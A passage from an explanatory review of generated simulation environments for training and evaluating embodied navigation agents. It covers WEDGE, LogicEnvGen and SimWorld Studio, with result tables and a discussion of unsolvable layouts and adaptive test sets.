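| 2B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 9B | 0.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| 27B | 20.2% | 26.8% | 22.6% | 31.6% |

To isolate the effect of variety, Kang and colleagues divided 200 training episodes among 1 to 30 environments. Using more environments raised the largest model's success rate by 5.5 points. With 329 test episodes, a success rate in this range has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the gain is only suggestive. It is consistent with the results from 2D games and ProcTHOR, where the number of layouts also mattered.

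*SimWorld Studio* also tested its agents on a separate benchmark, SimWorld-MMNav, where training raised the smallest model's success rate by 12 points. This test is less independent than artist-built houses were for ProcTHOR, because the benchmark belongs to the same SimWorld family of simulators, runs on the same engine and shares some authors with the paper.

In a further experiment, the generated environments had eight difficulty levels, each with longer routes and more obstacles than the one before, and the agent moved up a level when its recent success rate passed a threshold. After this training, the 9B model succeeded in 90% of the outside benchmark's episodes, compared with 72% after training at one fixed difficulty and 50% with no training.

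Without training, the model scored 50% in this test but 0.4% and 0.0% in the table above, although both tests use simulated cities on the same engine. A success rate for "navigation in generated cities" evidently means little unless the report also identifies the layouts, the distances and the time limit.

### Environments built from an agent's own failures

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, tried to generate the houses that a particular agent most needs to practise in. Their method, WEDGE, works in ProcTHOR and has four steps:

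1. Run the agent on a set of diagnostic episodes.
2. Show a language model 15 successes and 15 failures, and have it propose measurable features that might explain the difference. A program checks each proposal on the full set.
3. Take the feature with the largest gap in success rate, and build episodes in the range where the agent does badly by moving the target, changing the start or generating a new house.
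4. Run the agent five times in each new episode, and train only on those where it succeeds two or three times.

One of the features is the blind-path ratio, the share of the shortest route that the agent must walk before the target comes into view. If the target first becomes visible after 7 metres of a 10-metre route, the ratio is 0.7. High ratios were the main difficulty for Uni-NaVid, the navigation model that led the *NavVerse* tests, and for Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the same houses, a third agent, trained in ProcTHOR by reinforcement learning, had more trouble with targets that were hard to see from inside their own room.

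Zhang and colleagues compared one round of WEDGE with the same amount of training on random episodes and on episodes chosen only for being hard. A second round of WEDGE added further training, so its scores are not a like-for-like comparison with the alternatives. HM3D is the collection of scanned buildings on which ProcTHOR's own agents had mostly failed:

| Agent and test | Before | Random | Hard | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
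|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR-trained agent, ProcTHOR | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Uni-NaVid, ProcTHOR | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Uni-NaVid, HM3D | 69.2% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini, ProcTHOR | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.3% |
| Gemini, HM3D | 57.9% | 58.0% | 60.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |

Training on random ProcTHOR episodes made Uni-NaVid worse in ProcTHOR and in the scans, so adding layouts doesn't always help an agent that has already trained elsewhere. Hard episodes helped it slightly in ProcTHOR but not in the scans. Only WEDGE improved both scores. Gemini's gains are less certain because each of its tests had 300 episodes, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points per score.

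After the first round, training on the newly generated episodes alone left Uni-NaVid's score about the same as before, at 51.3%, while combining them with suitable episodes from existing houses raised it to 54.5%.

### Layouts as test cases

Generated layouts can also help find an agent's faults, as test cases do for software. *LogicEnvGen* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a household task whose correct steps depend on the situation, such as keeping a window closed and the temperature between 22 and 26 °C. A language model writes a decision tree that covers whether the window is open, how warm the room is and whether the heater is on. The system then builds a house for each situation that needs testing.

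Combining every branch of every subtask would produce too many houses. If one subtask has four branches and another has three, there are 12 combinations, but four houses are enough for each branch to appear at least once. However, a test that doesn't cover every combination can miss a fault that occurs only when two particular branches coincide, such as an open window and a heater that is already on.

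To measure how well such tests work, the researchers wrote one correct and three faulty policies for each of 25 tasks. These policies are hand-structured sets of rules, not trained networks, and a simplified simulator runs them. The table compares LogicEnvGen with three other ways of generating houses, all using the language model DeepSeek-V3:

| Method | Physical rules met | Decision branches covered | Faulty policies caught |
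|---|---|---|---|
| Holodeck, a generator of realistic houses | 100% | 37% | 27% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 52% | 63% | 59% |
| Prompting for varied output | 38% | 91% | 91% |
| LogicEnvGen | 100% | 99% | 95% |

Holodeck's houses broke no physical rules, but tests in them missed nearly three quarters of the faulty policies because the houses seldom varied the conditions on which the task depended. Environments generated by prompting for varied output exposed nearly as many faults as LogicEnvGen's, even though they failed most physical checks. Testing each policy in them took about 88 minutes of simulation, compared with 50 for LogicEnvGen. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced DeepSeek-V3, the two methods exposed the same share of faults.

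Worst-case search in DeepMind Lab looked for individual mazes in which an agent fails. LogicEnvGen instead lists the situations in advance and checks that each one occurs. This works only when such a list can be written, which is feasible for a household routine but much harder for a maze, where nobody knows beforehand which arrangement of walls will make an agent fail.

### Impossible layouts counted as failures

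If a generated layout has no solution, every agent fails in it, and the success rate blames the agent. Let v be the share of test layouts that are solvable and s the agent's success rate on those. Then

measured success rate = v · s.

An agent that succeeds in 90% of solvable layouts scores 90% on a test set where every layout is solvable, but 72% on one where a fifth are unsolvable. Agents tested on the same layouts keep their ranking, but an agent tested only on solvable layouts can outscore a better one whose test set includes unsolvable layouts.

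*SimWorld Studio* likely includes episodes that no agent can complete. Its program keeps an episode only if a walkable path of 3 to 20 metres leads to the goal. Under the published settings, an agent has 40 steps of 0.25 metres each, so it can travel at most 10 metres. Success requires being within 1 metre of the goal, so an agent cannot complete a route longer than 11 metres. If route lengths were spread evenly between 3 and 20 metres, about half the episodes would be impossible. One of the figures may be a misprint, since another part of the paper mentions a limit of 500 steps. Kang and colleagues note that a failure may come from a weak agent or a defect in the generated world.

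A path check like this one, or the one in ProcTHOR, shows that a route exists, but not that an agent can finish it in time. Running a capable reference agent is a stronger check. The slow controller in Jestel and colleagues' experiment solved 96.8% of the mazes within the time limit, so impossible mazes can't explain why the sparse policy solved only 3.3%.

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to every house. They run the correct policy first and discard the house as invalid if that policy fails. It might fail, for instance, because a coat that should be in the closet is on the bed. They count only the faults found in valid houses, since an invalid house makes every policy look faulty. Between 80% and 94% of LogicEnvGen's houses were valid, depending on the language model. This check needs a correct policy, which is seldom available for a task that people want a network to learn.

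WEDGE uses the agent itself to check that an episode is solvable. If the agent solves an episode two or three times in five, it must be solvable. This is sensible for training, but in a test the same filter would remove every layout in which the agent always fails, including solvable ones like the simple mazes that the DeepMind Lab agents failed to solve.

A task can be solvable even if every agent fails it. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which covers automatically generated tasks outside 3D navigation, describes nine that no tested agent solved, although the reference solution worked in all nine. A separate manual check found a wrong expected answer in one of 20 tasks (5%), but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

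The remedy for a faulty layout depends on the fault. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), unstable geometry requires repairing the scene, an impossible goal requires changing the task, and a faulty success signal requires repairing the evaluator. A faulty signal can also raise an agent's score by counting failures as successes.

Language models introduce errors of their own because their spatial reasoning is often wrong. In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an agent's path and had it rearrange furniture in ProcTHOR houses. If a proposed move would push a chair into a bed, a program slides the chair along the proposed line and stops it just before the collision. The model then checks the new floor plan for the intended effect. A chair can still block a doorway without colliding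 with anything, so the house also needs a path check. Yeo and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and have not yet trained an agent on the resulting houses.

### Tests that move with the agent

When a generator responds to an agent's performance, the agent's success rate on the generator's output may not show whether it has improved. WEDGE selects episodes that the current agent solves 40% or 60% of the time, so an agent could improve in every round and still score about 50% on each new selection. In *SimWorld Studio*, the agent's success rate fell each time the difficulty increased, then recovered, so a low point in training could mean progress.

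After one round of WEDGE, Gemini's main weakness changed from long blind routes to targets in small rooms of large houses. Each agent gets episodes aimed at its own weakness, so success rates on those episodes can't be compared between agents.

Both groups therefore keep the adaptive environments for training and measure progress on separate episodes. Zhang and colleagues used between 300 and 1,550 evaluation episodes per test, and Kang and colleagues used SimWorld-MMNav. Researchers who also want to test on adaptive layouts could save the layouts from every round and run each version of the agent on all of them.

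Another approach is to build every layout from a stated set of parameters. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) does this for 2D mazes, so the difference between any two mazes is known and their difficulty can be compared. The same settings can then generate a new test set to replace an old one. But equal settings don't guarantee equal difficulty for every agent. Two ProcTHOR houses with the same number of rooms and the same route length can differ in how soon the target comes into view, which greatly affected Uni-NaVid's performance.
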